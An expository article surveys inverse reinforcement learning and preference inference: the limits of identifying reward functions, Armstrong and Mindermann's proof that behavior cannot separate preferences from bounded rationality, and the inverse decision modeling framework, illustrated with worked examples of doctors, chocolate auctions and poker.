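# Inverse decision modeling and the problem of separating preferences from bounded rationality

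## How preferences are inferred from behavior, and where bounded rationality interferes

Preference inference estimates what a person or other agent wants from a record of what the agent does. Economists use it to predict how consumers will respond to a tax, psychologists use it to model how people understand one another, and computer scientists use it to give machines goals that nobody has been able to specify explicitly. All of them must assume something about how well the agent reasons. A driver who takes the coast road may like the view or may wrongly believe the road is shorter, and the record of the trip is the same in both cases.

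Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone cannot separate an agent's preferences from its bounded rationality. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, proposed a framework in which an investigator fixes some characteristics of a decision-maker and infers the others. Both build on a standard way of describing decisions.

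### The parts of a decision problem

A state is a condition the world can be in, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. For a doctor examining a patient, the states might be "ill" and "healthy", and the actions might be to order another test, to diagnose illness or to declare the patient healthy. The reward function R assigns each combination of state and action a number that measures how much the agent wants it. Declaring an ill patient healthy would get a large negative number, and ordering a test would get a small negative number. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The rest of the model describes the environment, mainly the probability that a given action leads from one state to another.

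The doctor cannot see directly whether the patient is ill, but has a belief, a set of probabilities over the hidden states, which changes as test results come in. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for the map from a reward function R to a policy. A perfect planner turns R into the policy with the highest expected total reward, while a shortsighted one might optimize only the next step's reward. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and biases. A candidate explanation of a policy is therefore a planner-reward pair, which is compatible with the policy if the planner produces exactly that policy when given that reward function.

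Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models, which predict actions from an agent's beliefs and goals, from inverse models, which infer beliefs and goals from actions. Inverse reinforcement learning is an inverse model that searches for a reward function under which an assumed planner, usually an optimal or nearly optimal one, would have produced the observed behavior.

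### Why infer a reward function at all

Imitation learning is simpler than inferring preferences. It fits a policy to recorded pairs of situations and actions, without inferring what the agent wanted. This is often good enough for reproducing what an expert does in familiar conditions, but the policy also reproduces the expert's mistakes and gives little guidance once conditions change. Armstrong and Mindermann say a reward function is more useful when a machine must outperform the people it learned from, when it must work in a new environment, and when someone needs to understand what it is doing.

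Economists also infer preferences to find out whether a change would leave people better off. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been so high for so long, and have varied so little, that economists cannot tell directly from past data what a lower tax would do. Instead, they estimated what car buyers want, then computed how buyers would behave and how well off they would be under untried tax rates. The largest application the survey reports is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred a reward function for routes from 110 million trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 percent.

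### What the behavior of a rational agent leaves open

Even if an agent is perfectly rational and an observer knows its policy and environment exactly, the observer cannot determine a unique reward function. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer one policy to another, so a constant reward function is consistent with any behavior.

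Even without that degenerate case, several transformations of R leave behavior untouched. One is rescaling. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the units, as from dollars to cents, and a perfect maximizer acts as before. Adding a constant c to every reward is equally idle if the process never ends, because the agent then collects an extra c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) whatever it does. (If an action can stop the flow of rewards, as a diagnosis might, the constant does matter: a positive one pays the doctor to go on testing.)

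Reward shaping is a less obvious way to change the reward without changing how policies rank. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over an endless run, the potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so the added terms sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions can't change this amount, so every policy keeps its rank. For example, a hiker who values only reaching the summit may take the same path as one who also enjoys every meter of ascent and regrets every meter of descent.

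*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much of the reward R remains undetermined when the policy is known. The agent it studies receives a bonus for acting randomly, so it takes every action with nonzero probability. With n states and k actions, R has n × k entries, but the policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, since the probabilities must add up to one. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state, which is the same freedom that a potential provides. An agent that always takes the best action reveals less, because its policy shows which action is best but not by how much.

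How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward function is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that most of the ambiguity is harmless if the goal is to compute an optimal policy for the environment that produced the data. It can do a great deal of harm in a different environment. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car whose inferred reward function mixes up the driver's preferences with the way city traffic moves. The car may drive well in the city but badly on country roads.

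Observing the agent in more than one environment removes part of the ambiguity, which Amin and Singh call experimental. They call the rest representational, because rescaling the reward function R or adding a constant to it only changes how the same incentives are written down. No number of observations of a perfect maximizer can remove this ambiguity. For rewards that depend only on the state, they proved that an observer who can choose the environments can recover R up to scale and a constant.

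The ambiguity from shaping can also be removed. When averaged over possible next states, the shaping term depends on the environment's transition probabilities, so two reward functions that recommend the same actions in one environment may recommend different actions in another. Cao and colleagues proved that, for the partly random agent they study, observing behavior in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities, or under two sufficiently different discount factors, determines R up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two such experts to determine R up to a constant. These results apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action. If the reward may also depend on the next state, Cao and colleagues note, shaping preserves the optimal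 policies in every environment, so changing the transition probabilities does not remove the ambiguity.

### Random error and systematic error

Everything so far took the agent's rationality for granted. People make mistakes, and under an assumption of perfect optimality one slip is enough to rule out the true reward function. The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are exponentially more likely:

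π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts optimally afterwards. β sets the level of noise. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect maximization. If one of two actions is better by one unit of reward, an agent with β = 1 picks it 73 percent of the time and an agent with β = 3 picks it 95 percent of the time. Mistakes that lose more reward are less likely, which is often a reasonable description of carelessness.

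This kind of noise carries information about R because the agent makes a mistake less often when it has more to lose by it. If β is known, the frequency of mistakes therefore determines the scale of R. Skalse and colleagues show that R can still be changed by shaping, or in ways that average out over the possible next states, without changing the policy. If β is unknown, the scale cannot be recovered either, because doubling R and halving β gives the same policy. This is a mild case of how a different assumption about what the agent wants can be offset by a different assumption about how well it reasons.

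The serious difficulty comes from systematic errors. In the Boltzmann formula, the agent takes the action with the highest Q most often, and random errors average out as observations accumulate. But a bias favors the same option every time, and a strong enough bias makes the agent choose the worse option more often. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality must then conclude that the agent prefers the worse option, and more data will make the observer more confident. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behavior very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

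Ho and Griffiths write that the assumption of human rationality "turns out to be false", and cite the work on heuristics and biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s. Much of this work concerns bounded rationality, which means decision-making limited by imperfect knowledge, limited computation or biased beliefs. Some departures from rationality may be sensible ways to save effort. According to the theory of resource rationality, which Ho and Griffiths review, people maximize expected reward given the time and effort that thinking takes. This may explain why a bias arises, but an observer who ignores the bias will still infer the wrong preference.

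Evans and colleagues made one of the first attempts to infer particular biases and preferences together. Their simulated agents could hold false beliefs and discount the future hyperbolically, which multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the discounting. With k = 1 and steps of a day, such an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and changes its mind when the thirtieth day arrives. A "naive" agent does not foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" agent does and may take a detour to avoid temptation. They put prior probabilities on the agent's preferences, beliefs, type, discounting and noise, and used Bayes' rule to infer which combinations best explained its movements around a small map of restaurants.

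In one test, the agent ate at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. Counting choices, or allowing only for noise, suggests that it preferred donuts. The richer model gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the cafe, because on its one trip there it took a route that looked deliberately chosen to avoid the donut store. Of 50 human judges who saw the same three episodes, 54 percent also thought the agent preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is hardly distinguishable from an even split. Agreement with human judges tests whether the model's inferences match people's, and people may be wrong. Evans and colleagues themselves called for a better standard.

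Their approach also needs a list of biases in advance, and any bias missing from the list would appear in the results as noise or as a preference. More than a decade later, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents, or on distinguishing an inability to optimize from irrational beliefs.

### Two doctors who behave alike

A small example shows how a preference and a bias can offset each other. Half of a clinic's patients are ill. A test is right 70 percent of the time for both ill and healthy patients, and a doctor can repeat it as often as seems useful. These figures come from a simulated diagnosis task in Jarrett and colleagues.

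Doctor A knows how accurate the test is and makes a diagnosis once 80 percent certain. Doctor B waits for 90 percent certainty but wrongly believes that the test is 80 percent accurate. The two thresholds represent the doctors' reward functions, since a doctor who cares more about avoiding a wrong diagnosis will want more certainty before making one.

By Bayes' rule, each positive result multiplies the odds of illness by the ratio of the test's accuracy to its error rate, and each negative result divides them by the same ratio. That ratio is 70/30, or about 2.3, for Doctor A and 80/20, or 4, for Doctor B. Only the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones matters, so both doctors' beliefs fit in a short table.

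| Surplus of positive results | Doctor A's belief that the patient is ill | Doctor B's belief that the patient is ill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70%, tests again | 80%, tests again |
| 2 | 84%, diagnoses illness | 94%, diagnoses illness |

The same applies in reverse to negative results. For every possible sequence of results, the two doctors stop at the same test and give the same diagnosis. An observer who assumes that both read the test correctly will infer that they have the same attitude to error, and will be wrong about Doctor B.

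The mistake has practical consequences. Both doctors are right about 84 percent of the time, which is good enough for A but less than B wants. If both learned the test's true accuracy, A would change nothing, but B would order tests until the surplus reached three and would then be right about 93 percent of the time.

Jarrett and colleagues produced a similar confusion in simulation with two agents that had the same reward function but different flaws. One overrated the evidence from the tests. The other read the evidence correctly but settled for less certainty, because the model penalized it for revising its beliefs. Both tended to diagnose after two positive tests, where an unbiased agent would have waited for three. In the true reward function, the penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a right one. Conventional inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that agents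 are rational, estimated this ratio at 2.70 for one agent and 2.60 for the other, with margins of about 0.3, so both flaws appeared as a weaker aversion to wrong diagnoses.

Observing Doctors A and B in a different environment would tell them apart. If 60 percent of patients were ill, and both doctors knew it, then after two negative results A would be 78 percent sure that the patient was healthy and would test again, while B would be 91 percent sure and would stop. This works only because the example allows just two candidate explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that when any planner could be the right one, no number of environments is guaranteed to be enough.

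## The argument that behavior cannot separate preferences from rationality

Doctors A and B behaved differently once the share of ill patients changed, but observing more changes of this kind may not expose every bias. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this "easy" version of the problem far from solved.

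Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer the same advantages. The observer knows the environment and the agent's policy π, which covers every state, including those the agent has never reached. Experiments would add nothing, because the observer can already predict their results. The model has deterministic policies and rewards between −1 and 1. It also covers agents with memory, since a state can include the whole history.

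### Any reward function fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The theorem also states that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. Knowing the policy therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that can never produce π.

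The planner in this proof is an absurd model of a person, but more believable planners cause the same problem. The post *toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes someone bidding for chocolate. Before each auction, the announcer mentions an irrelevant number, 60 or 0, and then describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). The person bids €50 or €30 for milk chocolate, depending on the number, and €40 or €20 for dark.

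Perhaps the bidder values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, and hearing the number raises or lowers each bid by €10, an effect psychologists call anchoring. But the bidder may prefer dark chocolate by the same margin and be swayed by the pleasant sound of "sweet" and the unpleasant sound of "sour", or may really enjoy chocolate more when it has a nicer description. In all three cases, the effect of the number could be a bias or a real pleasure in naming prices close to a number just heard. That makes six planner-reward pairs that produce identical bids, and picking one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids do not contain.

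Letting the bidder choose the number would not settle whether they are anchored or simply enjoy naming nearby prices. Someone with that preference would choose 0 so they could enjoy bidding low, while someone who knows about anchoring and wants to avoid it would choose their true valuation. But if the first bidder also enjoyed choosing their true valuation enough, they would act like the second. This extra preference seems far-fetched only because we already make assumptions about people, such as that they want to keep their money and have no special fondness for particular numbers.

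If two explanations predict the same data, collecting more of it cannot help distinguish them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a bound on the error in such cases. If two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that relies only on the records has at least a 50 percent chance of error in one of them, because its probabilities of choosing the two actions add up to at most one. Preferences can still be learnable when the candidate explanations predict different data.

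Bayes' rule doesn't help either, unless the observer starts with a view about planners. The probability of the policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

and P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation, has to come from somewhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

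Christiano concluded that to do better than the people it learns from, a machine has to identify which parts of their behavior are mistakes. Predictive accuracy, the usual standard in machine learning, does not show which parts these are, so Christiano called the error model "the main affair". Simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubted that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company, and thought that a full account of human imperfection would be about as hard to write down as a full account of human behavior.

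### How badly an observer could do

An observer who can't identify R might still look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well under every reward function. Regret measures how far a policy π falls short under a given R:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here V(π, R) is the expected total reward of π from the starting state, and V*(R) is the highest expected total reward of any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studied robots with arbitrarily corrupted reward signals. For any policy the observer adopts, there is a reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

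The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the best policy's total reward, M, and the worst policy's, m. This gap, M − m, is the largest possible regret. If the observer's policy earns v under R, it earns −v under −R, where the best possible total is −m. Its regret is therefore M − v under R and v − m under −R. These add up to M − m, so the larger is at least half the largest possible regret. For example, if M = 10 and m = −10, a policy that earns 6 under R has a regret of 4 under R and 16 under −R, and no policy can get both below 10.

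The same bound applies to an observer who never looked at the agent. But it concerns only the worst case, which may be a very strange reward function. An observer with good reason to think some reward functions much more likely than others could expect to do better, and the usual reason is simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

Theorem 1 belongs to a family of "No Free Lunch" results, which show that learning is impossible without assumptions about what is likely. The usual assumption is Occam's razor, a preference for simple hypotheses. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) formalizes this preference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. For example, a short program can output a million alternating zeros and ones, but a program that outputs the results of a million coin tosses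 almost certainly needs about a million bits. A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of complexity.

A simplicity prior works well for prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a proof that, when such a prior predicts a computable sequence, the number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. So a simplicity prior could help an observer learn the policy. Splitting the policy into a planner and a reward function is a different task. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs, all compatible with π. The last column describes a doctor according to each pair.

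| Planner | Reward function | Account of the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what the doctor does, and never errs |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Hates every action taken, and always picks the worst |

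None of these degenerate pairs needs a much longer description than π itself. The greedy planner needs only a loop over the actions and a comparison, and its reward function runs π and checks whether the action matches. Each pair is thus a program for π inside a short wrapper. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π, or therefore much simpler than the degenerate pairs.

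How much more complex the degenerate pairs can be depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if converting any planner-reward pair into a degenerate pair for the same policy, or into its own negative, never adds more than c bits of complexity. A language is reasonable if c is intuitively small. They show in Proposition 7 that, in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair compatible with π.

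Proposition 8 concerns the pair (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats any reward function the way p treats its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Given −R, −p returns p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So if (p, R) is compatible with π, (−p, −R) is too, and in a c-reasonable language their complexities differ by at most c bits. For example, a doctor who wants to heal patients and is good at it behaves exactly like one who wants to harm them but is so bad at it that they recover. A machine that adopted the second doctor's reward function and pursued it competently would harm patients.

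### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both propositions, but they only conjecture (Conjecture 9) that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the explanation a sensible person would give. Even small differences in length matter under a simplicity prior, because a hypothesis that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times more probable. Proposition 7 does not rule out that the sensible pair is the simplest of all. This could be true if the shortest program for a person's policy works by representing what the person wants and how the person errs, since each degenerate pair would then be slightly longer because it wraps that program in a few more lines.

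They argue for the conjecture partly from the complexity of human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of someone's behavior would have to specify the size of every such effect. The sensible pair is therefore complex, but the policy it explains is complex too, and this argument doesn't settle which is more complex.

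A better argument is that the sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks. Any planner-reward pair determines how far the person falls short of optimal behavior in each state. This shortfall is zero for the first two degenerate pairs and one unit of reward at every step for the third. For a sensible pair, it is a complicated function of the state, and the conjecture holds if deriving that function takes many extra bits even given the shortest program for the policy.

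Armstrong and Mindermann think it does, because people who see the same behavior judge it differently. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles where common choices violate a standard axiom of rationality, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This is good evidence that behavior alone does not determine the judgment, but weaker evidence about the number of bits, since choosing among a handful of rival accounts takes very few, as with the chocolate bidder. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that researchers have long failed to find a simple method for deriving preferences from behavior, which they call indicative but not a proof.

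Proposition 8 does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest, a pair with the opposite reward function would be at most c bits longer.

### Other languages and other kinds of simplicity

One objection is that complexity depends on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and note that in a contrived language the single symbol "0" could stand for the correct pair. Müller gives a similar example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). Given an ordinary computer and a string of a million random bits, one can build a second computer that prints the string when given "0" and otherwise runs the ordinary computer on whatever follows a "1". The second computer can still run every program, with one extra bit of input, but the string's complexity drops from about a million bits to one. Müller tried to establish a neutral standard by ranking computers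 by how easily they emulate one another. He proved that this ranking doesn't exist for the set of all computers, and argued that any other attempt would fail too.

So no theorem rules out a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. But its designer has to know which pair is sensible, or at least what sensible pairs look like, and the appeal to simplicity was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

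Another proposal is to count running time as well as length. This seems to penalize the greedy planner, which must run π once for every available action to find the one that earns the reward. It doesn't penalize the planner that ignores reward, which runs π only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way for the other two pairs to avoid this penalty. If the planner has access to the reward function's code, it can detect that the code merely wraps π and run π directly.

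Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a hybrid could still meet this requirement by using the planner that ignores reward in some states and the greedy planner in the rest, which allows the complexity to be split between planner and reward function in any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this hybrid may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to think a sensible pair would be simpler.

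These replies are less rigorous than the propositions. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* presents the argument informally. In a note introducing it, the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every machine learning technique for favoring simple models. Shah still takes the proof as a sign that those techniques would not be enough.

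### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about reward or rationality that observation cannot supply. They see "no reason for despair", because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set of such assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

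Armstrong and a reader of his post disagreed about how small that set could be. The reader argued that a few obvious constraints would be enough. For example, someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich evidently did not want to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that any particular wrong reward function is easy to exclude, but that a great many others are simpler than the right one, and excluding them all would amount to writing out the right one by hand. The reader was not persuaded, and neither side had a proof. However, the knife example already relies on a normative assumption, because it assumes that the person isn't trying to be stabbed and failing.

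The agent's internal workings are another possible source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is below one half, she seems to want to lose.

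Alice makes the same call in both cases, so her algorithm provides evidence that the call does not. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards would also help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we would interpret those hands using our own normative assumptions. Reading her algorithm also requires the assumption that a variable labeled as her chance of winning really represents that chance, and brains have no such labels.

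Armstrong's post describes an agent whose preferences are unclear even though its entire algorithm is known. It presses one button until an observer presses a switch, then presses a second button until the observer presses the switch again. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and the switch forces it to press the second. Perhaps it wants to press the second and the switch lets it do so, or perhaps the switch changes what it wants.

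Stronger assumptions about rationality allow stronger conclusions about reward, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows for agents still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent has "no regret", meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks toward zero, the observer can in general learn only which action the agent prefers in each state. If the observer assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the error in the inferred reward function cannot exceed a limit that depends on how often the agent visits each state. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent must estimate the value of every action exactly, which a boundedly rational person cannot do.

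## How inverse decision modeling describes a boundedly rational agent

Jarrett and colleagues cite and accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They offer a "middle ground" between assuming nothing about how an agent reasons and assuming that it reasons perfectly. The investigator specifies part of the explanation and estimates the rest from behavior.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) had earlier found similar evidence. It trained a model to learn a person's planner from data, without listing any biases in advance. This could give better estimates of the reward function than assuming the wrong bias. But the trainable planner was only an approximation, and using it in place of an exact planner lost far more accuracy than the learning gained. The paper concluded that some knowledge of human biases has to be built in.

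### Planners and inverse planners

In inverse decision modeling, a planner F takes a list of parameters θ and returns behavior, meaning the probability of each action after any history of observations. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner takes only a reward function, and the agent's biases are hidden inside it. Here the biases can be parameters too, alongside the reward function R. The investigator sets some parameters and leaves the others to be estimated. (Jarrett and colleagues call the fixed parameters "normative" and the inferred ones "descriptive".)

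An inverse planner G works in the other direction. It takes the observed behavior and the fixed parameters, and returns the values of the remaining parameters that bring the planner's output closest to what the agent did:

θ_inferred = G(observed behavior, θ_fixed)

fitted behavior = F(θ_fixed, θ_inferred)

The framework does not define "closest." An investigator might compare the action probabilities of the observed and fitted behavior, or the total reward each would earn.

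Running G and then F projects the observed behavior onto the nearest behavior that the planner can produce with those fixed parameters. Fitting a straight line to scattered points is the same kind of projection. The line may be the best available even if the points lie on a curve, and the curvature can't be detected from its slope. Similarly, if a person has a bias that F cannot express, the fit will either leave the bias out or absorb its effects into some other parameter.

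Many existing methods fit this description. The table lists four of those that van der Schaar (2021) places within the framework in the lecture slides *Quantitative Epistemology*.

| Method | Fixed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | No parameters, but the planner is assumed to be rational | The reward function R |
| Inverse active sensing | The deadline and the cost of information | How much accuracy, speed and efficiency matter to the agent |
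| Interpole | The set of hidden states | How beliefs change, and the beliefs at which the agent acts |
| Inverse bounded rational control | The reward function R | Flexibility, optimism and adaptivity |

The definitions allow an investigator to infer R and the biases together, but Jarrett and colleagues fix R in their demonstrations and infer only the biases. They ask how far someone's behavior departs from the ideal pursuit of a stated goal, rather than what that person wants.

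More recently, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) kept to this division in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, a study of 400 older adults who described aloud how they would walk through a supermarket and buy a list of ingredients. Everyone's model had the same reward function, with 1 point for each required item and a penalty of 0.02 for each step. The researchers then estimated how reliably each person chose the higher-valued move, along with four measures of how much time and talk this took. A participant who enjoyed wandering the aisles would get a lower score for reliability, because the fixed reward function gives no points for that pleasure.

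### Separating beliefs from decisions

Jarrett and colleagues divide the agent into a recognition policy, which turns observations into beliefs, and a decision policy, which turns beliefs into actions. For example, a doctor's recognition policy might turn a positive test into the belief that the patient is 80 percent likely to be ill, and the decision policy might turn that belief into an order for another test.

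Boltzmann rationality attributes all of an agent's errors to how it chooses actions. Doctor B overrated the accuracy of the test and so held a mistaken belief, but always acted sensibly on it. Representing this doctor requires a separate recognition policy. A model with both a recognition policy and a decision policy can also represent someone who misreads the evidence and acts erratically.

The same research group had already tested this idea with Interpole, the method introduced in *Explaining by Imitating* (2021). In a simulation of an agent with biased beliefs, the gap between the true and inferred beliefs was about 0.004 for Interpole and at least 0.083 for three methods that did not model the bias. Plain imitation, which infers no beliefs, predicted when the agent would stop testing about as well as Interpole did (errors of 2.22 and 2.14, with margins of about 0.5). As with Doctors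 A and B, a method's accuracy in predicting behavior did not show whether it had captured what the agent believed.

### Three information costs

Inverse bounded rational control is the instance of the framework that Jarrett and colleagues work out in full. It uses an idea from *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012), which models a bounded agent as maximizing expected reward minus a penalty for processing information. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) models the users of an automated assistant in the same way.

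The cost depends on how far the agent moves from a default. Suppose a doctor would, without thinking, be equally likely to order a test or make a diagnosis. Deliberation changes these probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of the change:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

Here π₀ is the default policy and π is the policy after deliberation. With natural logarithms, raising the probability of ordering the test from 50 to 73 percent takes 0.11 units of information, and raising it from 50 to 100 percent takes 0.69.

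Jarrett and colleagues apply this measure at three points:

- Decision cost, with weight α, measures how far the agent's choice of action departs from its default choice π₀.
- Specification cost, with weight β, measures how far the agent's model of the world departs from an unbiased starting view σ₀. For the doctor, this could be a view about the accuracy of the test.
- Recognition cost, with weight η, measures how far the agent's next belief departs from a default distribution of beliefs ρ₀.

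The agent maximizes its expected total reward subject to a limit on each of the three. The weights act as prices, in units of reward per unit of information, and replace the limits in the equations. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the Boltzmann formula given earlier, whose role 1/α now plays.)

*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) had already combined costs on actions and on models of the world, and proved that repeated calculation converges to a unique solution. Its agent could see the state of the world directly, so it needed no recognition cost. The paper addressed only the forward problem of computing behavior from known parameters.

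### The recursion

A doctor deciding whether to order a test must consider what the result might be, what to do next, and so on. Theorem 4 of Jarrett and colleagues expresses the value of this process in three nested equations. In simplified notation, b is the agent's current belief, b′ is its next belief, a is an action, m is a model of the world, s is the hidden state, and E denotes an average.

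V(b) = Eₐ[ Q(b, a) − α log( π(a | b) / π₀(a) ) ]

Q(b, a) = Eₘ[ K(b, a, m) − β log( σ(m | b, a) / σ₀(m) ) ]

K(b, a, m) = E[ R(s, a) − η log( ρₘ(b′ | b, a) / ρ₀(b′) ) + γV(b′) ]

The last equation defines K, the value of taking action a if model m is correct. K is the immediate reward, minus a penalty for revising the belief, plus the discounted value of the next belief. Q averages K over the models the agent considers and subtracts a penalty for departing from the unbiased view of them. V averages Q over the agent's possible actions and subtracts a penalty for departing from its default choice. Because K depends on V, a computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the values settle.

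Theorem 5 gives the policy that solves the recursion:

π(a | b) = π₀(a) exp( Q(b, a)/α ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rearrange the formula to get Q(b, a) = α log( Z π(a | b)/π₀(a) ) and substitute this into the equation for V. For any other policy π′, the right-hand side becomes α log Z − α D(π′ ‖ π). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so no other policy does as well.

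The same reasoning gives the agent's distorted model of the world:

σ(m | b, a) = σ₀(m) exp( K(b, a, m)/β ) / Z′

There is no corresponding formula for beliefs. Once a model m is given, Bayes' rule determines the next belief from the evidence, so the agent has nothing left to choose.

### Flexibility, optimism and adaptivity

Jarrett and colleagues call 1/α the agent's flexibility. When α is close to zero, deliberation carries little penalty and the agent takes the action with the highest Q. When α is very large, the agent follows its default whatever the consequences. If the default treats all actions alike, the policy is the Boltzmann policy. If the default favors some actions, the model also captures habit. For example, a doctor might by default order another test 80 percent of the time and make a diagnosis 20 percent of the time, in a case where the diagnosis is worth one unit more. The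 doctor then makes the diagnosis 40 percent of the time with α = 1 and 93 percent of the time with α = 0.25.

Optimism is 1/β. The formula for σ gives more weight to models in which the action would turn out well. Suppose a doctor has equal reason to think that a test is 60 or 80 percent accurate, and that ordering it would be worth 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. With β = 1, the doctor puts a probability of 88 percent on the higher accuracy. With β = 1,000, the probability is almost exactly 50 percent. Grau-Moya and colleagues also allow the corresponding parameter to be negative, which makes the agent pessimistic. At −1, the doctor would put a probability of 12 percent on the higher accuracy.

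This describes wishful thinking, which differs from an ordinary factual mistake such as Doctor B's single wrong figure for the test's accuracy. In this model, the distortion depends on the current belief and the action being considered, so a doctor can be too optimistic about the test when thinking of ordering it and view it differently at other times.

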